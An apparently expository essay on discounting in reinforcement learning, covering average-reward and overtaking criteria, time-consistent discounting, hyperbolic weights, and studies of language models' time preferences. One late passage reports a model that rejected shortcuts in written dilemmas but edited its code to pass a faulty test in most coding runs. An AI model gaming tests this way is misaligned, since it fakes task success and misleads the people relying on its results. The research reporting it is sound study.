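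At x = 0, an agent that simply solves its estimated MDP will wrongly choose right about half the time, however much data it has, because its estimate of x will be slightly positive. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats near-ties as ties. It explores at random, estimates the MDP and runs a form of policy iteration that works through the orders of bias one at a time. After t steps, it keeps every action within t^(−1/4) of the best at each order. This tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors. If x is exactly zero, HOPE therefore keeps both loops when it compares gains, then correctly selects left when it compares biases. If x is positive, the tolerance eventually becomes small enough to rule out left.

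Boone and Tuynman prove that, in any communicating MDP and for any order up to Blackwell optimality, the probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy goes to zero as it gathers more data. But the agent may never be able to confirm that its policy is correct. At x = 0, no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive x, for which left would be wrong.

Their main theorem shows that a learner in a communicating MDP can stop after a finite time with any chosen level of confidence if and only if the MDP has a single Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if its own gain and bias solve the average-reward optimality equations. The original two loops meet this condition, but they fail it at x = 0, where going left for ever and going right for ever are both Bellman-optimal.

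Boone and Tuynman show that uniqueness is necessary by starting with an MDP that has several Bellman-optimal policies. They pick one with a single recurrent class, slightly lower the reward for every action it doesn't take, and add a small chance of random moves, with rewards adjusted to match. The chosen policy is now the only one with the best gain. Doing the same for another such policy gives a second MDP that is almost identical to the first but has a different answer, so a learner can't be confident of either answer. When the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, it stays optimal under any small enough change to the MDP, so HOPE can stop once its uncertainty is smaller than a margin it calculates from its estimates.

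The condition is the same for every order of optimality, so asking only for the best gain doesn't make stopping easier. At x = 0, either loop achieves the best gain, but the learner can't certify either one. Boone and Tuynman consider it more promising to look for near-optimal policies.

### Choosing γ in an unknown environment

Naik and colleagues give two reasons why raising γ is a poor substitute for maximizing the average directly. Most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and the critical γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

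*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives an example that shows how long that can be. In a simplified version, an agent chooses once between two contracts on a process that starts in state 1. At each step the process moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability p, and from state 2 back to state 1 with a smaller probability q. The first contract pays 1 for each step in state 1, and the second pays 1 for each step in state 2. The process eventually spends most of its time in state 2, so the second contract has the higher average. But for any number N, the first contract is better for more than N steps if p is small enough.

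A discounted agent prefers the second contract only if γ is above 1/(1 + p − q). With p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, the averages are 0.09 and 0.91, and γ must exceed about 0.9991. Dividing both probabilities by ten leaves the averages unchanged but raises the threshold to about 0.99991. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every environment, even with only two states and one decision.

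## How can endless reward streams be compared without discounting?

Suppose one policy earns 1 per step forever, while another earns a million on its first step and then 1 per step. Both have a gain of 1, because the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the gain. Jonsson (2022) describes this in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* as the standard criticism of the average-reward criterion.

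One remedy is to compare the policies' running totals. The second policy's total is 999,999 higher after every step, so that policy is better however long the agent continues, even though both totals grow without limit.

### Ramsey's shortfall from bliss

Economists met this problem when planning for a society with no last generation. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weak imagination. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, collect similar remarks by later economists, including Roy Harrod's description of such discounting as "a polite expression for rapacity". Even a discount rate of 0.7% a year makes an enjoyment a century from now count half as much as the same enjoyment today.

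Without discounting, total enjoyment over endless time is usually infinite, so Ramsey instead added up how far enjoyment falls short of the highest possible rate. He assumed that there is a highest rate that the society can reach or approach, and called it bliss, or B. If U is the current rate of enjoyment, the shortfall is B − U. Under a good plan, the shortfall shrinks towards zero fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. The best plan has the smallest total shortfall. A plan that stays a fixed distance below bliss has an infinite total shortfall, so it can't be best.

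John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to find the best rate of saving. Suppose the nation is saving z pounds a year and decides to spend one pound more. It then needs about 1/z of a year longer to save the same amount, which delays its whole approach to bliss by that time and costs (B − U)/z. The extra pound brings some enjoyment m. At the best rate of saving, the cost and the benefit are equal, so

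z × m = B − U.

In Ramsey's illustration, bliss is 8 units of utility and a family has an income of £500. If it saves £300 and spends £200, its utility is 3 and spending another pound would add about 1/60. This is the right amount to save because the £300 saved times 1/60 equals 5, the gap between bliss and the family's utility. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

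Subtracting each moment's enjoyment from bliss is much like subtracting the gain from each reward, which is how the bias of a policy is defined. But the total shortfall has to converge. If rewards alternate between 2 and 0 forever, the total shortfall from their average of 1 also alternates and never converges.

### Three ways to compare running totals

In the 1960s economists began to compare plans by their running totals directly. Let Dₙ be the total of the first n rewards in stream u minus the total of the first n rewards in stream v. This is u's lead after n steps. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, set out two of the resulting criteria side by side, and Arthur Veinott proposed the third for MDPs in 1966:

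- **Overtaking** (Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, 1965): u is at least as good as v if Dₙ ≥ 0 for every n from some point on.
- **Catching-up** (David Gale, 1967): u is at least as good as v if lim inf Dₙ ≥ 0. For every ε > 0, the lead must stay above −ε from some point on.
- **Average overtaking**: u is at least as good as v if lim inf (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)/n ≥ 0.

One stream is strictly better if it is at least as good as the other but not the other way round. A few pairs show how the criteria differ:

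| Stream u | Stream v | Lead Dₙ | Overtaking | Catching-up | Average overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | u | u | u, by 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | u | tie | tie |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0.5, 2, 0, 2, … | 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, … | no ranking | no ranking | u, by 1/2 |

In the first row, u is never behind, but v draws level on every second step. Some authors say that u overtakes v only if its lead is strictly positive after every step from some point on. By that definition, u catches up with v but doesn't overtake it. In the second row, both streams add up to 1, and u leads only because its rewards come earlier. The lead tends to zero, so the catching-up criterion treats the streams as equal.

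Authors use different names for these criteria. Jonsson, for example, calls Gale's catching-up criterion "overtaking". Authors also disagree on what makes a policy optimal. Most require its stream to be at least as good as every other policy's from every starting state. Others, including many who study economic growth, require only that no other policy is strictly better.

### When no policy stays ahead

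The third row of the table comes from a small MDP that Jonsson adapts from Denardo and Miller. The agent chooses once, at the start. Going left pays 2 and going right pays some amount c. Both choices lead into the same two-state cycle, which pays 0 and 2 alternately, but they enter it at opposite points:

left: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
right: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Left's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, left is ahead after every odd step and behind after every even one. Neither choice is at least as good as the other under the overtaking or catching-up criterion, so no optimal policy exists. If "optimal" only means that no other policy is better, both choices are optimal, and this definition doesn't help choose between them.

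An agent that knows when the task will stop can choose actions according to whether the number of remaining steps is odd or even. *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space* (Brown, 1965) gives an MDP in which the only plan that is best for every number of remaining steps alternates forever between two rules for picking actions. Even so, Brown proved that there is always a stationary policy whose n-step total stays within a fixed constant of the best possible, however large n is.

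Even without cycles, an MDP may have no overtaking-optimal policy. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) reports that Brown also constructed such an MDP, and gives another in which no stationary policy meets a strong form of the criterion. Without cycles, the difference in total reward between two stationary policies with the same gain converges, but it may approach zero with alternating signs, as in 1/2, −1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that neither policy stays ahead permanently.

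Eric Denardo and Uriel Rothblum returned to overtaking in MDPs in 1979. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Leizarowitz, 1996) derives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for a policy to be overtaking-optimal when there are finitely many states.

### Averaging the lead

Average overtaking avoids the problem with odd and even steps. In the left-or-right example, left's average lead is 1 − c, so left is better if c is below 1, right is better if c is above 1, and they tie if c is 1. Unlike average reward, this criterion counts a one-off reward in full. If c is a million, right's average lead is 999,999.

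In *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, Denardo and Miller (1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal under this criterion. In *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Lippman (1969) proved that in finite MDPs the average-overtaking optimal policies are exactly the 1-optimal ones, now called 0-discount optimal or bias-optimal.

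After n steps, a stationary policy's expected total reward is n times its gain, plus its bias, plus a term that averages out to zero over time. If one policy has a higher gain, its lead grows without limit. If the gains are equal, they cancel, and the average lead is the difference in bias. In the example, left has a bias of 1/2 and right has a bias of c − 1/2, so left's average lead is again 1 − c.

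Unlike Blackwell optimality, the criterion therefore can't separate policies with the same gain and bias. Jonsson notes that with infinitely many states, a 1-optimal policy may not be average-overtaking optimal, but every average-overtaking optimal policy is 1-optimal.

### What Jonsson's axioms force

Jonsson asks whether any criterion besides averaging the lead could count every reward equally, take account of finite improvements and still have optimal policies. He starts from five axioms on how to rank streams, listed in the first five rows below. The last row adds a condition that he uses later.

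| Condition | Discounted sum | Average reward | Catching-up | Average overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Raising any reward makes a stream better | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A2. Swapping two rewards in a stream makes no difference | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A3. If u beats v whenever both are cut off after n steps, for all large n, then u is at least as good as v | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A4. Delaying both streams by a step and giving both the same first reward keeps their order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
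| A5. Adding the same stream to both keeps their order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A6. Any two streams from stationary policies can be ranked | yes | yes | no | yes |

Jonsson's first theorem shows that if a stationary policy is optimal among stationary policies under a ranking that satisfies A1 to A5, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them. Such a ranking can therefore narrow the set of average-overtaking optimal stationary policies, possibly to none, but can't add to it.

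The left-or-right example shows how the axioms compare endless streams. Let u be the stream from going left. Going right pays c and then gives u one step late, so its stream is (c, u). Suppose a ranking that satisfies the axioms ranks (c, u) at least as high as u. By A4, adding c to the front of both streams keeps their order, so (c, c, u) is at least as good as (c, u), and therefore at least as good as u. But u is the same as (2, 0, u), so it differs from (c, c, u) only in the first two rewards. By A2 and A5, only the sums of those rewards matter, and by A1 the larger sum is better. So 2c must be at least 2, which means the ranking can't favour right unless c is at least 1.

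In general, the fair compensation for postponing a stream by one step is its long-run average reward. Jonsson and Voorneveld call this the compensation principle. It gives the 1/2 in the first row of the earlier table, because the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 1, 0, 1, 0, … postponed by one step with no compensation, and the average reward is 1/2.

Under A1 and A4, those two streams cannot be equally good. Some economists object that they should be, since both give a reward of 1 on every second step, but that view requires giving up one of the two axioms. Let u be 1, 0, 1, 0, … and v be 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so that u = (1, v) and v = (0, u). If u and v were equally good, A4 would make (1, u) as good as (1, v), which is u. Since u would be as good as v, which is (0, u), it follows that (1, u) would be as good as (0, u). But A1 makes (1, u) strictly better, because its first reward is larger and the two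 are otherwise identical.

The five axioms allow a ranking to leave some streams unranked, as catching-up does. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) adds A6 and a continuity condition. Under the continuity condition, if u is at least as good as v with every bonus added to its first reward, however small, then u is at least as good as v without a bonus. Average overtaking is the only ranking of streams from stationary policies that satisfies all seven conditions. A1, A5 and the compensation principle alone give the same result.

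Requiring a ranking of all possible streams is impractical. Jonsson and Voorneveld report that complete rankings satisfying A1 and A2 exist, but that nobody can describe one explicitly. Proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist but gives no way to construct them.

The axioms also apply to expected rewards, so they rule out risk aversion. A1 requires an agent to prefer an even chance of 1 or 4 to a certain 2, because the gamble's expected value is 2.5.

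### Reaching a goal eventually

Comparing long finite runs can also distinguish between policies that are all certain to reach a target. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) say that one policy overtakes another if, at every step after some point, it has a strictly higher probability of having reached the target. They call a policy overtaking-optimal if no other policy overtakes it.

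In one example, a steady policy has an 11% chance of reaching the target at each step, while a fast-start policy has a 50% chance on the first step and 10% on each later one. The fast-start policy is more likely to have reached the target after each of the first 52 steps, and it leads by 39 percentage points after the first. The steady policy overtakes it at step 53 and stays ahead, but its lead never exceeds about 0.008 percentage points.

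The fast start needs 6 steps on average, compared with about 9 for the steady policy, and a discounted agent prefers the fast start at every γ between 0 and 1. If reaching the target gives a single reward of 1, both policies' expected totals approach 1, so they tie under catching-up and average overtaking. The strict comparison favours the policy that does better in rare, very long runs, which few designers would want if time matters at all.

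An overtaking-optimal policy may not exist here either. Suppose action a reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Action b reaches it with probability 3/4, but if it fails, the next step cannot succeed, and each later step succeeds with probability 1/2. Over two steps, both actions succeed with probability 3/4, so b's advantage after the first step disappears after the second. A policy that chooses at random between a and b always has some chance of having just used b and still holding that advantage, which puts it ahead of every deterministic policy. Shifting some of the probability of using b to later steps produces a policy that is ahead of that one, and this can be repeated without end.

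Such examples depend on exact ties. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution that makes every transition possible, one deterministic stationary policy almost surely overtakes every other stationary policy from every starting state. In the long run, each step under a given policy multiplies the chance of not yet having reached the target by a fixed factor, and the policy with the smallest factor overtakes the others. This factor is 0.89 for the steady policy and 0.9 for the fast start. The same result holds when the goal is to avoid a state for as long as possible. The proof covers only stationary policies, and it is still unknown whether some deterministic stationary policy is also optimal, in a slightly stronger sense, when compared with policies that change over time.

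## Which kinds of discounting keep an agent to its plans?

Every ranking in Jonsson's comparison keeps two reward streams in the same order when both are delayed by one step and preceded by the same reward. People's choices often break this rule. In a standard example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day, even though the payments and their dates haven't changed.

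A way of discounting is time-consistent if a plan that is best now is still best when the agent reaches its later steps. A time-consistent agent may change its plan when it learns something new, but never just because time has passed.

Hyperbolic weights can produce the reversal. They multiply a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discount roughly in this way. With k = 1, the two payments are worth

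100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44

on day 0, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55, so it takes the $100. The switch comes when the $100 is nine days away, at which point the two payments tie.

These weights are extremely steep, but gentler ones also cause reversals when the premium for waiting is smaller. With k = 0.013, an agent waits for the $110 on either day. Offered $101 instead of $110, it plans on day 0 to wait and then takes the $100 on day 30. With exponential weights, the extra day always multiplies the value of the later payment by γ, so the agent waits for the $110 if 1.1γ is above 1, however far away the payments are.

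### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to change with the agent's age. Let wₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward that arrives at step t. They prove that the discounting is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ w₀(t) for all t ≥ k.

If an agent's later discount weights are proportional to its original weights for the same dates, switching to the later weights multiplies the value of every remaining reward stream by the same positive number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

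For the converse, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at step t₁ and a reward r₂ at step t₂. At the start, it prefers r₁ if w₀(t₁)/w₀(t₂) is greater than r₂/r₁. If the ratio of the two weights is different at step k, there are rewards for which r₂/r₁ lies between the old and new ratios, and the agent reverses its preference. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between any two weights fixed, so its new weights are proportional to the old ones.

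Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential ones are consistent. This follows from the theorem. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. After one step, every remaining delay is shorter by one, so consistency requires a single number α with

w(n − 1) = α w(n) for every n ≥ 1.

Each weight is then 1/α times the one before it, so w(n) = γⁿ w(0) with γ = 1/α. An undiscounted sum is the case γ = 1, which is also consistent wherever the totals are finite.

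An agent can use other weights and still be consistent if it attaches them to dates instead of delays. The table shows the value of the $110 divided by the value of the $100, as seen from three different days. The agent plans to wait whenever this ratio is above 1.

| Weight of a payment | Day 0 | Day 21 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + days from today) | 1.066 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| 0.95 to the power of days from today | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.045 |
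| 1/(1 + days from day 0) | 1.066 | 1.066 | 1.066 |

The same distinction applies to deadlines. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores the rest is consistent, because the deadline stays fixed. If the agent instead always counts rewards from the next 1,000 steps equally, it is inconsistent, because each step brings one more reward into range.

### A reward postponed for ever

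Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an agent can do with a moving deadline. At step n, their agent can either collect a single reward of n/(n + 1) or wait, so the reward on offer is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The agent counts the rewards of the current step and the next one equally and ignores everything later.

At step 1 the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 on the next step, so it waits, intending to collect the 2/3. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 on the next step, so it waits again. It keeps waiting for ever and receives nothing. The greedy agent in Strauch's undiscounted example also waited for ever, but this agent does so even though it cares about only two steps.

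An agent with γ = 0.9 assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 to collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. It therefore plans to collect at step 3, and it still chooses to collect when it reaches that step.

Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so in principle they have the same fault. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious failures seem rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games keep increasing the reward for delay.

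An agent loses little if its discounting is only slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter show that its loss, measured with its original weights, is at most the total amount that the weights change from step to step, plus a small remainder. Rounding errors in an exponential discount factor therefore cause little loss, and so does ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant step. In the waiting example, even a two-step lookahead is enough if the agent also discounts by 0.9. At step 3 it collects, because 0.75 now is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the next step.

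### What can an inconsistent agent do?

Another example from Lattimore and Hutter separates three responses. An agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between a reward of 3 immediately and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at the third step. At the start, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

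| Rewards | Value at the start | Value of what remains at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then stop | 8 | – |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that follows its latest plan continues, expecting 9. At the second step it prefers the immediate 3, so it ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that can commit in advance gets 9. One that can't commit but foresees what it will do takes the 4 at once and gets 8.

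Commitment can be worth paying for. In the two-payment example with k = 1, an agent on day 0 would pay up to 21 cents, the difference between 110/32 and 100/31, to make sure it later waits for the $110.

If the agent can't commit to a plan, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game, each choosing one action by its own weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history, the self whose turn it is can't do better by changing its action while the later selves keep to the policy. If the game has a last step, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards from it, as in the example.

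Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists when the game has no last step. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards are bounded, and that the expected value of the remaining rewards goes to zero over time. The proof sets all rewards after step n to zero, which gives a finite game with an equilibrium. As n grows, some of these equilibria agree on more and more of the early steps, and the policy they converge to is an equilibrium of the original game.

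There may be several equilibria. The agent with the two-step lookahead has exactly two. In one it collects at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. The current self collects if the next self will wait, because it then sees no reward on the next step, and it waits if the next self will collect, because it prefers the larger reward. The odd policy yields 1/2 at step 1 and the even policy yields 2/3 at step 2. Both are far better than postponing for ever, and the first self would choose the even policy. In general, the selves may disagree about which equilibrium to play, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

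### Hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Hyperbolic weights also cause trouble for the algorithms. The Bellman equation relies on the rewards after the first step being worth γ times what they will be worth at the next step. With k = 1, the return is

G = r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3 + r₃/4 + …

At the next step, the agent will value the remaining rewards at r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + …. Its current weights on r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the weights it will use then. These ratios differ, so the value of the next state doesn't determine the value of the current one.

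Including the date in the state gives a Bellman equation for the plan made on day 0, with a discount factor of (1 + t)/(2 + t) at date t. That factor approaches 1 as t grows, so there is no fixed factor below 1 to use in a contraction proof.

Hyperbolic discounting can also make the return infinite. If every step gives a reward of 1, the return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. It is about 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million. Raising the weights to a power above 1 makes the sum finite, but the agent is still inconsistent. Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end and have finite values.

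They get round the missing Bellman equation by writing the hyperbolic weight as an average of exponential ones:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore the average of the ordinary discounted values over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1, and each of those values satisfies its own Bellman equation. In practice, Fedus and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the values for a limited number of discount factors at once, then take a weighted sum. The identity requires the same policy at every γ. If Q-learning runs separately at each γ, each run estimates the value of a different policy, the one that is best for that γ, and the average of those values can be higher than the hyperbolic value of any single policy.

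### When the risk of stopping is unknown

If a process has a known probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, that risk acts as a discount factor of γ. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that a constant but unknown risk can lead to hyperbolic weights instead. Suppose the agent considers every γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that the process lasts t steps is then the average of γᵗ over that range, ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

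Sozou's version uses continuous time. The process stops at a constant rate λ, so it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and the agent's belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over this belief gives

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

Other beliefs lead to other curves.

Fedus and colleagues tested their method on a problem with such a risk. An agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. In each run the environment draws a new stopping rate, with mean k = 0.05, and doesn't reveal it. The hyperbolic agent, which uses a mixture of discount factors, estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single discount factor, 0.975, had an error of 0.566 but still led to the right choice of path. When the rate instead came from a uniform distribution with the same mean,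 the hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly disappeared. Its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a single discount factor.

They also added the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent for Atari video games, and scores improved in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of values and used only one discount factor to choose actions did almost as well. So the gain came mostly from learning at several horizons at once, which seems to improve what the network learns, and not from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting has not become standard since. *Why wait?* (2026) says that designers of reinforcement learning systems still mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience.

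An agent that holds Sozou's beliefs and learns from its own survival does not reverse its plans. After τ steps without a stop, high risks have become less plausible, and Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's belief in each γ by γ^τ. The chance of lasting t more steps is now

∫₀¹ γ^(τ+t) dγ / ∫₀¹ γ^τ dγ = (1 + τ)/(1 + τ + t).

On day 0, the agent expects to survive the next day with probability 1/2. On day 30, that probability is 31/32, so the $110 tomorrow is worth about $106.60 and the agent waits for it, as planned. Its weights on day τ are 1 + τ times its weights on day 0 for the same dates, which is the proportionality that Lattimore and Hutter require. The weights also remain proportional under any other belief about a constant risk. The agent reverses its plan only if it forgets the evidence and returns each day to its original belief, as the hyperbolic Atari agent in effect does by applying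 the same weights at every step.

Sozou's argument can therefore justify hyperbolic weights on a given day, but not a change of mind about the same two payments. On day 0, a person with these beliefs can consistently prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and also $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Asking both questions on the same day can't distinguish this person from someone who will abandon the plan and take the $100 on day 30.

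### Time preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models a questionnaire of this kind, offering a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the choices at each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model treats as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the weight for that delay is 1/2. They left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve.

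A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the weights that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to future rewards, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. The researchers infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this. For example, a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month leaves a reward 60 months away with 1.6% of its value, while an exponential discount of 1% per month leaves it with 55%.

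Studies disagree on whether language models discount more steeply than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that all the models tested did so, over delays of up to 50 years. Two 2026 studies used the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is more than 200 days for the models and about 77 for people. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven recent models and found median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Both the models and the questions differ from those in the 2024 study, so it's unclear how much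 of the change comes from newer models.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It then fitted an exponential discount curve, which has a constant annual interest rate, to each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. Newer models tended to be more consistent, and adding the user's name to the prompt made no significant difference. A single rate fitted the choices of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview less well, partly because the model was more impatient over one month than over longer periods. Most of the fitted rates are close to ordinary interest rates, so the models may have been doing a financial calculation for the user instead of expressing a preference about time.

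A model's explanation may not show what its answers mean. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the 20 cents when the earlier payment fell to 16. Asked why, it cited hyperbolic discounting as a common human pattern. In a pilot by Ozer and Nti, the model Qwen chose the later payment on all 27 items in the Kirby questionnaire, on the grounds that an AI has no "subjective time preference". When they asked it to answer again as if under pressure, it chose the immediate payment on 21.

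Ozer and Nti's main experiment shows that much of this effect comes from the earlier answers in the conversation. The pressure wording multiplied k by 2.8 in a fresh conversation and by 12.6 when it followed an earlier set of answers. They conclude that a model treats the repeated question as a request for a different answer. Because no time had passed between the models' choices, their reversals are not evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

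Some models' choices don't form a sensible pattern. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not show this pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could meet. A small version of Qwen picked the larger payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose the smaller payment at least 95% of the time.

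The closest evidence on whether stated choices predict behaviour concerns preferences about other things. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, because most earlier studies had asked for preferences without any consequences. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, but these answers had no consequences either. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models endorse with their choices in specific dilemmas. The correlation improved when models could decline to state a preference between values, but fell to about zero or below when they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas.

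Ozer and Nti compared answers with actions more directly. They gave five models written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work, then coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs by changing its program to pass the faulty test. Two Claude models also rejected every shortcut, and they never cheated.

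## Is discounting a preference or a convenience?

If γ expresses a preference, changing it changes what counts as success. Agents with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 then have different objectives, and neither is wrong for failing to meet the other's. If γ is a convenience, success is measured by something else, such as the final score in a game, and the best γ is the one that leads to the highest score. In the two-loop example, going left at γ = 0.8 is correct if γ is a preference, but it is a mistake if γ is a convenience and the designer wanted the highest average reward.

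### Axioms that lead to discounting

The case for treating discounting as a preference is that the discounted sum follows from conditions that a reasonable ranking of reward streams should meet. Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted sum in 1937 as a way to measure utility from a person's choices, and disclaimed any link between it and welfare. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans published axioms that lead to it.

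Two of the axioms determine the form of the weights. Independence requires that the trade-off between two dates doesn't depend on what happens on other dates, so the utility of a stream is a sum with one term per date. Stationarity, also one of Jonsson's axioms, requires that two streams stay in the same order when both are delayed by one step and the same reward is placed in front of each. This makes each date's weight the same multiple, γ, of the one before, so the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

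Stationarity alone doesn't make γ less than 1, since the catching-up criterion is stationary and counts all rewards equally. The impatience comes from also requiring every infinite stream to have a finite utility. With γ = 1, the value of the stream 1, 1, 1, … would have to satisfy V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution. Ramsey rejected impatience on ethical grounds, and Jonsson avoids it by comparing streams without giving each one a number.

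Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, cites a review that found little empirical support for the discounted sum as a description of human choices. People often choose irrationally, so Pitis doesn't count this against discounting. He instead asks whether a rational agent has to discount at a fixed rate.

### A factor that depends on the action

In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table compares a designer's utilities for several plans with the values from an MDP (γ = 0.9) whose rewards fit the first five rows.

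| Plan | Designer's utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, jump after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |

The last two rows are in the wrong order, and no other fixed γ corrects this. To fit the first five rows, the reward for each step must be 60 − 70γ along the high path and 70 − 80γ along the middle path. The value of staying on a path forever is its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, and this is 10 lower on the high path for every γ. All seven utilities fit if the discount factor is 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 for every other action.

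Pitis derives such variable factors from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, applied to lotteries over plans. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in actions it will never take. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent's ranking of the plans that could follow an action to be the same before and after it takes that action. The seventh requires the distant future to matter less and less.

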